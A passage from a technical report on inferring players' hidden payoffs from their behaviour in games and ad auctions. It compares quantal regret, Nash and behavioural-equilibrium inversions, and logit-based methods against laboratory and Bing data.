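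But Z isn't the same for every value, and Nisan and Noti concede that treating it as constant makes the model unrealistic. A rough calculation for Game 1 suggests that Z is more than ten thousand times smaller when x is 0 than when x is 10. This is because nearly all of the row player's 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences contain Up in about half the rounds, and against the recorded column player, a sequence like that has a regret of about 4.7 if x is 0 but only 1.3 if x is 10. Leaving Z out gives 10 eight times as much weight as 0, whereas including it would make 0 over a thousand times more probable than 10.

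The full model gives this absurd answer because λ multiplies the average regret over the record rather than the loss from each choice. At λ = 3, regret has very little effect, and a player who followed the model would act almost as if tossing a coin every round. A row player who went Up in only 11% of rounds would then need an extremely strong reason to avoid it, such as a payoff of 0. The estimator works in this example only because Nisan and Noti left out Z.

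Statisticians have another way to justify such weights, which does not require a probability for each possible record. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, weight a prior by an exponential of any loss that measures how badly a candidate fits the data. The result is called a *Gibbs posterior*. According to *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), these weights strike the best balance between a low expected loss and staying close to the prior. Applied to regret, this means that no other set of weights w makes

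(average regret under w) + (1/λ) × (divergence of w from the prior)

smaller, where the divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. On this reading λ is the exchange rate between fitting the record and keeping to one's prior, and nobody has to believe that players generate their actions in the way the Bayesian argument supposes.

Quantal regret differs from this theory in how it weights the data against the prior. Martin and Syring multiply the average loss by both a constant and the number of observations, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. Quantal regret multiplies average regret by λ alone. The estimate for Game 1 would therefore still be 10.2 if there were 2,000 rounds at the same frequencies instead of 200. Under Martin and Syring's formula, with the constant set to match λ = 3 at 200 rounds, it would rise to 12.9, and with more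 rounds it would converge to the candidate with the least regret.

Economists have used similar averages since Chernozhukov and Hong proposed them in 2003. *The ABC of Simulation Estimation with Auxiliary Statistics* (2015) describes them as appealing partly because the average is much easier to compute than the best-fitting value and nearly equal to it in large samples. For quantal regret, the two must differ, because the best-fitting value in Game 1 is wrong by 3.7 however long the record is. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best-fitting value therefore don't justify the method. It makes sense only if regret is a lasting feature of how people play and not noise that averages out.

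This also limits what the observer can learn about λ from the record. Martin and Syring stress that the data contain no direct information about the corresponding constant in their formula. They tune it by resampling the data, so that the ranges contain the best-fitting value as often as they should. In Game 1, the target of this tuning would be 13.7.

### How much the prior contributes

Since the data never overwhelm the prior, the choice of candidate values affects the estimate even when the record is very long. Starting the grid for Game 1 at 5 instead of 0 raises the estimate from 10.2 to 10.9, and starting it at −20 lowers the estimate to 9.5. Extending the top of the grid from 22 to 40 has no visible effect, because candidates that high have practically no weight.

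The range of 0 to 22 also reflects knowledge of the true payoffs, because it runs exactly from the lowest payoff in the experiment to the highest. Its midpoint, 11, is only 1 away from the true x, so the method might succeed by pulling bad estimates towards a well-chosen middle, an effect statisticians call *shrinkage*. Hiding each of the row player's four payoffs in turn, with the same record and λ = 3, helps to separate shrinkage from the effect of lopsided regret.

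| Hidden payoff | True value | Equilibrium estimate | Quantal regret, grid 0 to 22 | Quantal regret, grid 0 to 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up, Left | 10 | 13.7 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Down, Left | 9 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Down, Right | 10 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 9.0 |

Equilibrium overestimates both payoffs from Up, which the row player seldom chose, and underestimates both payoffs from Down. Quantal regret moves all four estimates in the right direction. Shrinkage towards the middle, 11, can't explain this, because the estimate for Up and Left moves past 11 and the estimate for Up and Right moves away from it. With the wider grid, the prior mean is 20, far from every true value, yet the estimates barely change, and the last one improves.

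In the second row, starting the grid at 0 makes the estimate somewhat worse, because an average of numbers between 0 and 22 can't be 0. With a grid from −20 to 40, the estimate would be 1.6 instead of 5.3. In general, an end of the grid matters when regret is nearly flat on that side. For Down and Right, regret rises by only 0.04 per unit above its minimum, so the weight takes about eight units to fall by a factor of e. Cutting the grid off at 22 therefore excludes candidate values that would have affected the estimate.

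One session isn't enough to settle this for the other games. Over all 108 sessions, Noti found that candidate ranges of up to 40 increased the errors of every method she compared. Quantal regret was still the most accurate, but its larger errors show that some of its accuracy in these games comes from a good choice of range. She also found that it seldom makes large errors, but its estimates are very close to the true value less often than those of methods based on behavioural equilibria. An estimator that pulls its estimates towards the middle of the range would behave this way, though averaging over a lopsided regret curve could have a similar effect.

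In Nisan and Noti's auction experiments, shrinkage is harder to rule out. The true values lay between 21 and 45 coins, and the candidates between 1 and 60. An observer who ignored the bids and guessed the midpoint of the candidates, 30.5, for everyone would have been off by at most 14.5 coins. If the true values were spread evenly, that guess would typically have missed by six to nine coins. The min-regret estimate did about as well, with a typical error of 8.0 in the auctions that search engines use. An estimator that mixed the two could easily beat the min-regret estimate without a better theory of how people bid. A fair test of quantal regret would also compare it with this uninformed guess.

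Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, applied the method to two weeks of data on several thousand advertisers on Bing. They found the quantal regret estimates more stable than the min-regret estimates and less sensitive to errors in the estimated clicks and costs. One reason to expect this is that the value with the least regret can jump when two distant candidates are nearly tied. By contrast, *GMM is Inadmissible Under Weak Identification* (2022) proves that, for a closely related average, a small change in the criterion can change the estimate by only a proportionately small amount. Noti and Syrgkanis also judged the quantal estimates more reasonable in how far they implied advertisers bid below their values and in how those values changed from day to day.

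But their candidate values ran from 1% of each advertiser's average bid to six times that bid, so the prior mean was always about three times the average bid. Estimates anchored to the average bid in this way will look steady and differ from the bids by a plausible amount even if the regret calculation adds little. As in the earlier study of Bing, the data could not show whether the steadier estimates were more accurate.

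## Assuming noisy choice: inverting behavioural equilibria

The Nash equilibrium estimate of 13.7 for Game 1 is based on the inference that Up and Down must have had the same payoff because the row player occasionally chose Up. But people also pick worse options by mistake. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace models of such mistakes back to experiments on perception. Subjects asked which of two lights is brighter seldom err when the difference is large, but are close to guessing when it is tiny. If people choose actions in games the same way, an observer can estimate how much worse an action is from how often they choose it.

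### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built an equilibrium concept on this idea in 1995. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better actions more often but not always, and each player correctly anticipates how often the others choose each action, mistakes included. In the usual version, called *logit*, the row player in Game 1 chooses Up with probability

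q = exp(λ × U) / [exp(λ × U) + exp(λ × D)],

where U and D are the average payoffs from Up and Down, given how often the column player goes Left. The number λ is the player's *precision*. At zero, the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows, the player gets closer to always choosing the best response. (The λ in quantal regret is a different number.)

One way to derive the logit formula is to assume that the player misjudges the payoff of each action by a random amount every round, then picks whichever action looks best. The formula follows if these errors are independent draws from the extreme value distribution. The random amounts could also represent passing moods or private information that affect what the player wants but that the observer can't see.

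To invert the equilibrium, divide the probability of Up by the probability of Down and take logarithms, which gives λ × (U − D) = ln(q/(1 − q)). If the column player goes Left in a share p of rounds, U is px and D is 10 − p, so

x = 10/p − 1 + ln(q/(1 − q)) / (λp).

The first part, 10/p − 1, is the Nash equilibrium estimate. The rest corrects for noise and is negative if the row player chose Up less than half the time. Noti sets λ to 1.05, the value that best fits play across the twelve games in the experiment. With p = 0.68 and q = 0.11, the correction is −2.9 and the estimate is 10.8, much closer to the true value of 10 than the Nash estimate.

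The Nash equilibrium estimate barely uses how often the row player chose Up, but that frequency is informative when choices are noisy. Under the logit formula with λ = 1.05, choosing Up in 11% of rounds means Up pays 2.0 points less than Down on average. Choosing it in 5% of rounds would mean 2.8 points less, and choosing it in 1% would mean 4.4 points less. If the row player had chosen Up in 60% of rounds, the estimate of x would be 14.3.

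The formula works badly for very rare actions. If the row player had never chosen Up, the logarithm would be minus infinity and there would be no estimate. Choosing Up in 2% of rounds rather than 1% changes the estimate of x by a whole point, although a few slips of the finger could account for the difference.

### Three other models of how people err

Noti also inverted three equilibria that describe in more detail where the mistakes come from. In an *action-sampling equilibrium*, a player remembers a sample of the opponent's past actions and best-responds to it. A sample of 12 fits these games best. Suppose x is 10.5. Up is the better response only if at least 11 of the 12 remembered actions were Left, which happens 6.5% of the time against a column player who plays Left in 68% of rounds.

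Because the number of Lefts in a sample is a whole number, the predicted frequency of Up changes in steps as x varies. It is 6.5% for every x between 9.9 and 11, then jumps to 20.8% once x exceeds 11, when ten Lefts are enough for the row player to choose Up. No formula can recover x from the frequency, so Noti's method searches a grid of values for the one whose predicted frequency is closest to the observed one. In Game 1 that value is 11, where ten Lefts produce a tie and the row player tosses a coin. If a range of values fits equally well, Noti takes the midpoint.

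In a *payoff-sampling equilibrium*, a player remembers six payoffs from playing Up and six from playing Down, and chooses the action with the larger total, without needing to think about the opponent. They err when one of the samples comes from unusually lucky rounds. This model also requires a search, which gives an estimate of 10.8 for x.

In an *impulse-balance equilibrium*, players look back after each round, and if their other action would have earned more, they feel an impulse to switch in proportion to the payoff they missed. In equilibrium, the impulses towards Up and towards Down balance. Losses count double, where a loss is any shortfall from the payoff the player could have guaranteed with a single action. The row player can guarantee 9 by always choosing Down. In practice, the method halves the part of a payoff above 9 instead of doubling the shortfall below it.

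After choosing Up against Right, the row player got 0 and could have got 10, which counts as 9.5. After choosing Down against Left, they missed x − 9, which counts as half that amount. The impulses balance when

q(1 − p) × 9.5 = (1 − q)p × (x − 9)/2.

This gives a formula for x and an estimate of 10.1. The formula changes if a different action has the highest guaranteed payoff, so the observer has to check several cases. The equation printed in Noti's paper leaves out the row player's own frequencies, q and 1 − q. Without them, the estimate would be 17.9, so the omission is probably a slip in the notation.

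Researchers disagree about which of these models describes people best. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected some errors in the original analysis by Selten and Chmura and found that all four fit about equally well and clearly better than Nash equilibrium. In a reply with the same main title, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) maintained that the two sampling models fit better than quantal response equilibrium. The choice of model matters little for x in this session, where the four estimates range from 10.1 to 11.

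However, three of the methods rely on a number, either a precision or a sample size, that researchers estimated by fitting the model to these same games with all the payoffs known. An observer who doesn't know the payoffs has to get that number from somewhere else. Impulse balance has no such number, but it fixes in advance how much more losses count than gains.

### Why precision and payoffs are hard to separate

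In the logit formula, precision only multiplies payoffs, so a careless player with high stakes can look exactly like a careful one with low stakes. A row player goes Up 11% of the time with a precision of 1.05 and a loss of 2 points from going Up, or with a precision of 0.525 and a loss of 4 points.

Even when three payoffs are known, as in Game 1, the observer has one equation but two unknowns. Every row of this table fits the row player's choices perfectly.

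| Assumed precision (λ) | Estimate of x |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.83 | 10.0 |
| 1.05 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 13.1 |
| infinite (Nash equilibrium) | 13.7 |

A change in the opponent's behaviour could provide a second equation. Suppose in another session the column player went Left in 80% of rounds and the same row player went Up in 35%. Only one pair of values fits both sessions, an x of about 10.8 and a precision of about 1.04. This works because the three known payoffs fix the scale. It also assumes the row player was equally precise in both sessions.

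The observer could also try to estimate the precision from the column player, whose payoffs are all known, and assume that both players are equally precise. In Game 1, the two players' payoffs always add to 18. Against a row player who goes Up 11% of the time, Left therefore pays the column player 8.89 on average and Right pays 9.10. Yet the column player went Left in 68% of rounds, and no positive precision makes a player choose the worse of two actions more often. If we use the average frequencies from all twelve groups that played Game 1, Left becomes slightly better than Right and the estimated precision is about 6. The column player's two actions pay almost the same, so a small change in how often the row player goes Up completely changes the estimate.

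### Recovering payoffs in zero-sum games

The problem is easier to analyse in zero-sum games, where a single table gives both players' payoffs. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study the case where the observer already knows the precision. They assume *entropy regularization*, meaning each player acts as if they received a small bonus for being unpredictable. With the right bonus, each player's best strategy follows the logit formula exactly. A zero-sum game of this kind has only one equilibrium, so the observer doesn't have to work out which one the players chose.

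As in Game 1, taking logarithms turns the equilibrium into linear equations. If one player has m actions and the other has n, comparing each player's other actions with their first gives m + n − 2 equations. Two players with ten actions each therefore give 18 equations for 100 unknown payoffs. To reduce the number of unknowns, Liao and colleagues assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. In a contest over delivery routes, for instance, the features might be distance and tolls. The equations determine the weights if and only if d of them are linearly independent, so there can be at most m + n − 2 weights.

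The method counts how often the players chose each action, puts those frequencies into the equations, and finds the weights that fit best by least squares. With N independent rounds, Liao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors in the payoff table add up to at most the order of

[m² + n² + (m + n) × log(1/δ)] / N.

Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many rounds. If both players have twice as many actions, keeping the total error the same also takes about four times as many. If too few equations are independent, the method instead returns all the weights up to a maximum size that nearly satisfy them. This set contains every possible answer with high probability, and shrinks towards the true identified set as N grows.

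*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (November 2025) builds on an earlier version of this work and drops the assumption that the observer knows the precision. The least-squares step still works, but now gives the weights multiplied by the precision. Suppose there are two weights and the step gives 1.5 and 2.0, a vector of length 2.5. The paper assumes that the true weights have length 1, so the precision must be 2.5 and the weights 0.6 and 0.8. If the true length were 5, the precision would be 0.5 and the weights 3 and 4.

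The paper proves that, once the length is fixed, the answer is unique if and only if the equations contain enough independent information and at least one player favours some actions over others. Completely even play would imply that all the weights are zero, which contradicts the assumed length. When every action has at least some minimum probability, the errors in both the weights and the precision are at most of the order of

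√[(m + n) × log(1/δ) / N].

In simulated games with ten actions per player, five weights and 10,000 rounds, the blind method's average error in the weights was 0.12. The earlier method's error was 0.14 when given the correct precision, 0.50 when given twice the correct precision, and 1.04 when given half. The last two errors are about what one would expect from getting the scale wrong, since doubling the assumed precision halves the estimated weights, and the true weights had a length of 1. The blind method did as well as the earlier method with the correct precision, but it was given the length of the weights instead, and few observers of real players would know either the length or the precision.

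### Games whose circumstances change

Both papers also cover *Markov games*, where the players' actions affect the situation they face next. For example, two competing shops set prices and order stock each week, and their orders determine how much they can sell the week after. In these models the players look ahead but, as in a Markov perfect equilibrium, can't punish each other for past behaviour.

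A player's choices now reflect the total value of an action, including what it leads to later. To recover the immediate payoff, Liao and colleagues start from the last round and work backwards. In each round, they estimate the total value of each action from the players' choices and use the record to estimate which situation tends to follow. They then subtract the discounted value of that situation from the total.

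The observer has to supply the discount factor for this subtraction. Suppose the players' choices imply that an action has a total value of 10 and leads to a situation with a value of 8. The immediate payoff is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 if the discount factor is 0.9, and 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 if it is 0.5. An observer who assumed 0.5 when the players' discount factor was 0.9 would underestimate their patience and estimate a payoff more than twice the true one.

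The immediate payoffs in a given round are unique only if the equations contain enough independent information in that round and in every later one. Each situation must also come up often enough for the observer to see how the players behave in it. Liao and colleagues prove that, under these coverage conditions and some further assumptions, the largest error in the set of possible payoffs shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the observer sees the whole game played.

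### Errors that can explain any behaviour

All of these results assume that errors follow the logit formula. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proves that without a strong assumption of this kind, a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game. This remains true if the observer requires the errors for different actions to be independent, or to have the same distribution, but not if the observer requires both.

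In Game 1, for example, if x were 20, Up would earn the row player 13.6 points on average and Down 9.3, so one would expect them to go Up most of the time. But they would go Up exactly 11% of the time if they underestimated Up by 5 points in 89% of rounds and overestimated it by about 40 in the other 11%, errors that average out to zero. If x were 0, they would also go Up 11% of the time if they overestimated Up by 10 points in those rounds and underestimated it by 1.2 in the rest. Both values of x therefore fit the record perfectly. Haile and colleagues point out that, if such errors are allowed, play in a single game contains no information about unknown payoffs.

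They contrast this with a 1994 result by Steven Berry. If the observer fixes the distribution of errors and sets one of the average payoffs to zero, exactly one set of average payoffs produces the observed frequencies. The logit formula can therefore turn any frequency of Up between 0% and 100% into a value of x, so a wrong assumption about errors won't show up as a poor fit to the row player's choices.

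Goeree and colleagues wrote their 2005 paper in response to an early draft of this argument. They agree that unrestricted errors can explain anything, but consider errors like the ones above economically meaningless. They propose four conditions instead of a specific formula. Every action has some chance of being chosen, and small changes in payoffs never cause sudden jumps in behaviour. Raising an action's payoff makes a player choose it more often, and players choose better actions more often than worse ones. These conditions rule out five-sixths of all possible combinations of choice frequencies in one version of matching pennies, a game where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

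The conditions are much less informative about x. Since the row player chose Up less than half the time, Up must have paid less than Down, so x is below 13.7. But the row player's frequencies set no lower limit. An observer who wants an estimate such as 10.8 has to assume a particular formula, and the logit formula isn't always plausible, because it implies that a difference of 25 cents has the same effect whether the stakes are pennies or hundreds of dollars. Goeree and colleagues discuss an alternative in which choices depend on the ratio between payoffs, which fits better in experiments where the stakes vary widely. With that formula, doubling every payoff leaves choices the same, so an observer can't infer the overall scale of the payoffs from them. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, avoids choosing a formula by using a solution that is a set of outcomes.

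Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across related games, assuming the errors keep the same distribution. If the column player's behaviour didn't change, the strange errors that made an x of 0 fit Game 1 would keep the row player at exactly 11% Up for any x from 0 to 15. An experimenter who raised x from 0 to 10 and saw Up become more common could therefore reject those errors. An experimenter could also remove an action. If the opponents behave as before, the player should not become less likely to choose any of the remaining actions.

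Errors may not stay the same across games. Haile and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate a new precision for each version of an experiment, and that several studies found that a single precision predicted poorly across games. The best-fitting precision also changes as players gain experience. This is a problem for any observer who wants to borrow a precision, such as 1.05, from another experiment.

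Later studies tested quantal response without assuming the logit formula. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) used a series of matching pennies games and rejected the hypothesis for the pooled data, but could not reject it for over half of the individual players. In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) let both the errors and the value people place on money take almost any form. They proved that an experimenter can recover both by varying the monetary payoffs enough across games, if neither changes from game to game.

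In their own matching pennies experiment, this flexibility reduced the share of participants whose behaviour contradicted quantal response from 70% to 30%. The data strongly rejected the logit formula. Small and extremely large errors were more common than under a logistic distribution, and moderate ones were rarer. Hoelzemann and colleagues also found that participants tended to choose the action at the top of the screen. An observer who used the logit formula would mistake this habit for a preference. In Game 1, if the row players favoured Up as though it paid half a point more than it did, the estimate of x would be too high by about 0.7.

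## Tests on players whose true values were known

The studies of Bing and Swappa could not compare their estimates with players' true values, which were unknown. In a laboratory experiment the true values are known, because the experimenter chooses the payoffs and pays people accordingly. Nisan and Noti compared estimates with true values in the twelve small games that include Game 1 and in an advertising auction they had run themselves.

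### Twelve small games

Selten and Chmura recruited 864 students and divided them into 108 groups, each with four row players and four column players. Each group played one game for 200 rounds, and a computer paired its members at random in every round. After each round, each player saw what their opponent had chosen and earned, but players couldn't take notes or talk. Six of the twelve games were *constant-sum*, meaning the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, such as 18 in Game 1. Twelve groups played each of these, and six groups played each of the other six.

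For every group, Nisan and Noti hid each of the game's eight payoffs in turn and estimated it from the rest. They scored each method by its *root mean square error*, the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors. In games with payoffs between 0 and 22, the error was 3.41 points for inverting the Nash equilibrium, 3.25 for min-regret and 2.29 for quantal regret. Quantal regret's estimates were within 3 points of the true payoff 82% of the time, compared with 75% for min-regret and 69% for Nash equilibrium.

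Min-regret had a slightly lower error than Nash equilibrium only because the candidate values were rounded to whole numbers. With candidates 0.001 apart, both methods had an error of 3.41. Assuming low regret instead of equilibrium therefore didn't improve accuracy here, but averaging over the candidates did.

More data would not have helped much. Nisan and Noti also pooled all the groups that played the same game, which gave them six or twelve times as much data per estimate. If chance had caused most of the error, pooling should have cut it by more than half. The Nash error fell only to 3.12 and the quantal regret error to 2.01, so most of the error probably comes from people not behaving as the methods assume.

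Quantal regret had the lowest error in eleven of the twelve games, but the choice of method mattered more in some games than in others. In Game 1 its error was 3.01, compared with 4.92 for Nash, but in Game 6 all three methods were off by about 1. Selten and Chmura point out that when the equilibrium is close to even mixing, every reasonable theory predicts about the same play. They included few such games because they wanted to tell the theories apart. A more typical set of games might have shown a smaller advantage for quantal regret.

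### How much the observer already knew

The observer in these tests had a lot of help, knowing every payoff but one and an accurate range for that one. Nisan and Noti also tested a narrower range on the constant-sum games, lowering its top to the game's total, which no payoff in such a game can exceed. This reduced the Nash error from 3.42 to 3.06 but raised the quantal regret error from 2.14 to 2.33, presumably because removing high candidates lowers an average even when it was not too high.

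They then used the fact that the payoffs in each cell add up to 18. An observer who knows this can also learn about the row player's payoffs from the column player's choices. Combining the two players' results reduced every method's error, and min-regret's was the lowest.

| Constant-sum games | Players treated separately | Players combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.06 | 2.35 |
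| Min-regret | 2.90 | 1.66 |
| Quantal regret | 2.33 | 1.94 |

The Game 1 session used throughout this report suggests why. The row player's choices give an estimate of 13.7 for x. The column player gets 18 − x in the same cell, and is indifferent between Left and Right when x = (1 − q)/q, where q is the share of rounds in which the row player goes Up. Since q was 0.11, this gives a second estimate of 8.1. The two estimates err in opposite directions, so their average, 10.9, is close to the true value of 10. The quantal regret estimates from the two players are 10.2 and 7.6, and their average, 8.9, is slightly further from the true value. Quantal regret is thus not always the best method for these games, although few observers outside a laboratory will know that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which this averaging requires.

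### Behavioural equilibria on the same games

Noti scored the four behavioural equilibria on the same 108 groups, using a finer grid that slightly changed the quantal regret result.

| Method | Root mean square error | Average error | Within 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action-sampling equilibrium | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
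| Impulse-balance equilibrium | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

Quantal regret had the lowest root mean square error despite fewer close estimates, because it rarely made large errors. Action sampling had a slightly lower average error, so the order of the top two depends on the measure. Among the behavioural methods, quantal regret's lead was statistically significant only over impulse balance. All four behavioural methods were significantly better than Nash equilibrium.

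Three of the behavioural methods also benefited from a precision or sample size that researchers had fitted to these same games. Impulse balance did not have this advantage, and it was the most sensitive to the range of candidate values. When Noti raised the top of the range from 22 to as much as 40, impulse balance had a larger error than Nash equilibrium.

A model that predicts behaviour well may still recover payoffs poorly. The four behavioural models fitted play about equally well in the reanalysis by Brunner and colleagues, but Noti found that both sampling methods recovered payoffs significantly better than impulse balance. The reanalysis also suggests a possible improvement, because in data from other experiments the other three models predicted play better than impulse balance once they also gave extra weight to losses. Noti's comparison reuses the data on which Nisan and Noti first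 tested quantal regret, so it is not an independent replication.

### Advertising auctions with assigned values

In the auction experiment, 120 people bid in 24 sessions of five. Each session ran one auction per second for 25 minutes, or 1,500 auctions, and bidders could change their standing bids at any time. The five positions on the page had click rates from 2% to 38%. The experimenters assigned each bidder a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. Half of the sessions used VCG auctions, where truthful bidding is best, and half used GSP auctions. In half of the sessions of each type, the experimenters told the bidders their values. The other bidders saw only their earnings and had to work out what a click was worth.

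The bidders never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even in VCG auctions where they knew their values. Yet towards the end, the auctions achieved roughly 90–95% of the greatest possible total value. The bids must therefore have contained a lot of information about the values.

The table compares the errors that Nisan and Noti found with the error from an uninformed guess of 30.5 coins for every player, an error calculated for this report.

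| Root mean square error, in coins | VCG | GSP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average bid (truthful equilibrium) | 6.46 | – |
| Varian's equilibrium | – | 9.73 |
| Best response to varying rivals | – | 9.87 |
| Min-regret | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 5.09 |
| Guessing 30.5 for everyone | 8.85 | 8.85 |

In the GSP auctions, both equilibrium methods did worse than the uninformed guess, and min-regret was only slightly better. Leaving out the first half of each session as practice lowered the two equilibrium errors to about 8.0, the min-regret error to 6.6 and the quantal regret error to 4.5. All the methods did better when the bidders knew their own values. The quantal regret error was 3.7 coins for GSP bidders who knew their values and 6.2 for those who had to deduce them. For Varian's method, the errors were 6.9 and 11.9. Real advertisers often have to estimate what a click is worth,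 so the larger errors may be more realistic.

Quantal regret clearly beat the uninformed guess, and a rough calculation suggests that shrinkage towards the middle of the range does not fully explain its accuracy. A weighted average of each min-regret estimate and 30.5, with the best possible weight, would have an error of about 5.1 coins in VCG auctions and 5.9 in GSP auctions if the errors of the two were unrelated. Quantal regret's errors were lower, at 4.2 and 5.1. The average's error would be larger than calculated because the two tended to miss in the same direction. Both put low values too high, and both put the highest value too low in VCG.

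### Why low values came out too high

Before proposing quantal regret, Nisan and Noti tested min-regret on these auctions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2018). They measured errors as a percentage of the true value, using the second half of each session. In VCG auctions, min-regret and the average bid both had an error of 23.4%. In GSP auctions, the error was 25.5% for min-regret, 28.9% for best response and 30.6% for Varian's method. Only the difference between min-regret and Varian's method was statistically significant.

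The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the bidder's value. Bidders with the highest value earned within 6% of what their best fixed bid would have brought them, while those with the lowest value earned less than half of what theirs would have. Because the experimenters assigned the values at random, differences in skill or education can't explain this. Nisan and Noti suggest that bidders with low values were frustrated at staying in the poor positions that suited them, and so kept bidding too much to try to win.

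An observer who assumes low regret will misread these high bids as evidence of high values. Min-regret overestimated the three lowest values in both types of auction. In GSP auctions, its estimates of the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value. It significantly underestimated the highest value in VCG auctions but not in GSP auctions.

Quantal regret reduced this bias because of the shape of the regret curves. A bidder with a low value usually gets few clicks, so assuming an even lower value barely changes the implied regret, but assuming a higher one raises it a lot. Averaging therefore pulls the estimate down. For bidders with high values, the asymmetry is reversed, and averaging pulls the estimate up. In VCG auctions, the correlation between a bidder's value and the size of the error was −0.34 for min-regret and −0.12 for quantal regret. In GSP auctions, it was −0.31 for min-regret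 and −0.22 for quantal regret.

Nisan and Noti had noticed these lopsided curves in the auction data and found that an average weighted by one over the regret improved the estimates. The auctions had helped to inspire quantal regret, so they were not a completely fresh test of it. Nisan and Noti also tried to correct the bias directly by dividing each GSP estimate by the average overestimate for bidders who usually finished in the same position. This helped all the methods, but they needed the true values to calculate the correction, so the result shows at most how much an observer could gain from understanding the bias.

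Some of the bias may also not be error. The "true" value in this experiment is the number of coins the experimenters paid for a click. If some bidders also enjoyed being at the top of the page, their high bids partly reflected what they wanted. An estimate that includes this enjoyment could help predict their next bids, but it would overstate how much money the auction creates for them.

### Forecasting real bids

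When nobody knows the true values, forecasts can test the estimates indirectly. Noti and Syrgkanis used their quantal regret estimates to predict bids on Bing. They assumed that each advertiser follows a simple learning rule. After every hour, the advertiser raises the bid if a slightly higher one would have earned more and lowers it if a slightly lower one would have, with larger changes when the potential gain is larger. They used each advertiser's past bids to fit the rule's one further unknown, how strongly the advertiser reacts.

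Noti and Syrgkanis compared this rule with the assumption that advertisers always best-respond to the previous hour, and with statistical methods that extrapolate from past bids. In the ordinary test, the methods had to predict the last 10% of each advertiser's record, about 20 hours on average. For the harder test, they chose 762 days on which an advertiser bid significantly more during the day than at night, fitted the methods to the nighttime bids, and predicted the daytime bids.

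| Average error as a share of the bid | Ordinary hours | Days with higher bids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rule | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Random forest (a machine-learning method) | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Prophet (a forecasting program from Facebook) | 11.4% | 19.1% |

The learning rule predicted less accurately than past bids while conditions were stable, but more accurately when bidding changed. This is encouraging for a platform trying to predict how advertisers will react to a new auction design. But the learning rule also had more information, because it used hourly data on what different bids would have cost and how many clicks they would have brought. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the same kind of data to a neural network, its error on the changed days was only slightly higher than the learning rule's. Much of the advantage therefore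 seems to come from the market data, and not necessarily from inferring the advertiser's value.

The forecasts are also a weak test of the estimated values. The fitted strength of reaction can partly make up for a wrong value, and all the forecasts based on advertisers' payoffs used the quantal regret estimate, so they can't show whether another estimate would have done worse. A single value per click may also be too simple. When Noti and Syrgkanis added a term for how visible an advertiser wants to be, the average error in ordinary hours fell from 12.0% to 10.8%, and the forecasts improved for 68% of advertisers. If advertisers care about being seen as well as clicked, an estimate of their value per click will partly reflect that motive.

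### Simulated drivers

More recently, *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compared three methods on artificial players, using a game in which two drivers meet at a crossing and each decide whether to go or wait. A driver's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as the risk of a collision, and each method tries to recover the weights from a record of the drivers' actions. An older method looks for payoffs that make the record an approximate correlated equilibrium. The other two methods are new. One finds the correlated equilibrium, and the payoffs behind it, that make the record most likely. The other assumes that each driver makes a noisy best response to the other driver's last action.

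In the simplest version, the true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one driver and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. After 2,000 observations, the average error was 0.126 for the older method, 0.084 for the new equilibrium method and 0.131 for the noisy-response method. Guessing 0.5 for every weight would have given an error of 0.15, so only the new equilibrium method was much better than that guess.

The noisy-response method was also unstable. Its error was 0.155 after 500 observations, 0.433 after 1,000 and 0.131 after 2,000. Over the same three records, its estimate of the first driver's precision went from 0.5 to 2 and back to 0.5. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the temporary rise in error to sampling noise, which matters more when the estimated precision is high. Another likely cause is that precision is hard to separate from payoffs. The four outcome frequencies contain only three independent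 numbers, too few to determine two precisions and both drivers' weights.

They then used SUMO, a traffic simulator, to make the payoffs depend on the cars' speeds and distances. With 2,000 observations, the new equilibrium method had an error of 0.017, compared with 0.043 for the noisy-response method and 0.111 for the older method. But the observations came from a correlated equilibrium, which the new method assumes. In the one test where the simulated drivers acted without coordination, the researchers concentrated on the noisy-response method. It predicted 72.6% of actions correctly, whether they estimated the drivers' precisions or set both to 1, but they did not report how close its estimated weights were to the true ones. The study did not include a regret-based method, so it doesn't show whether quantal regret would also do well with drivers.

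### Why these experiments barely tested patience

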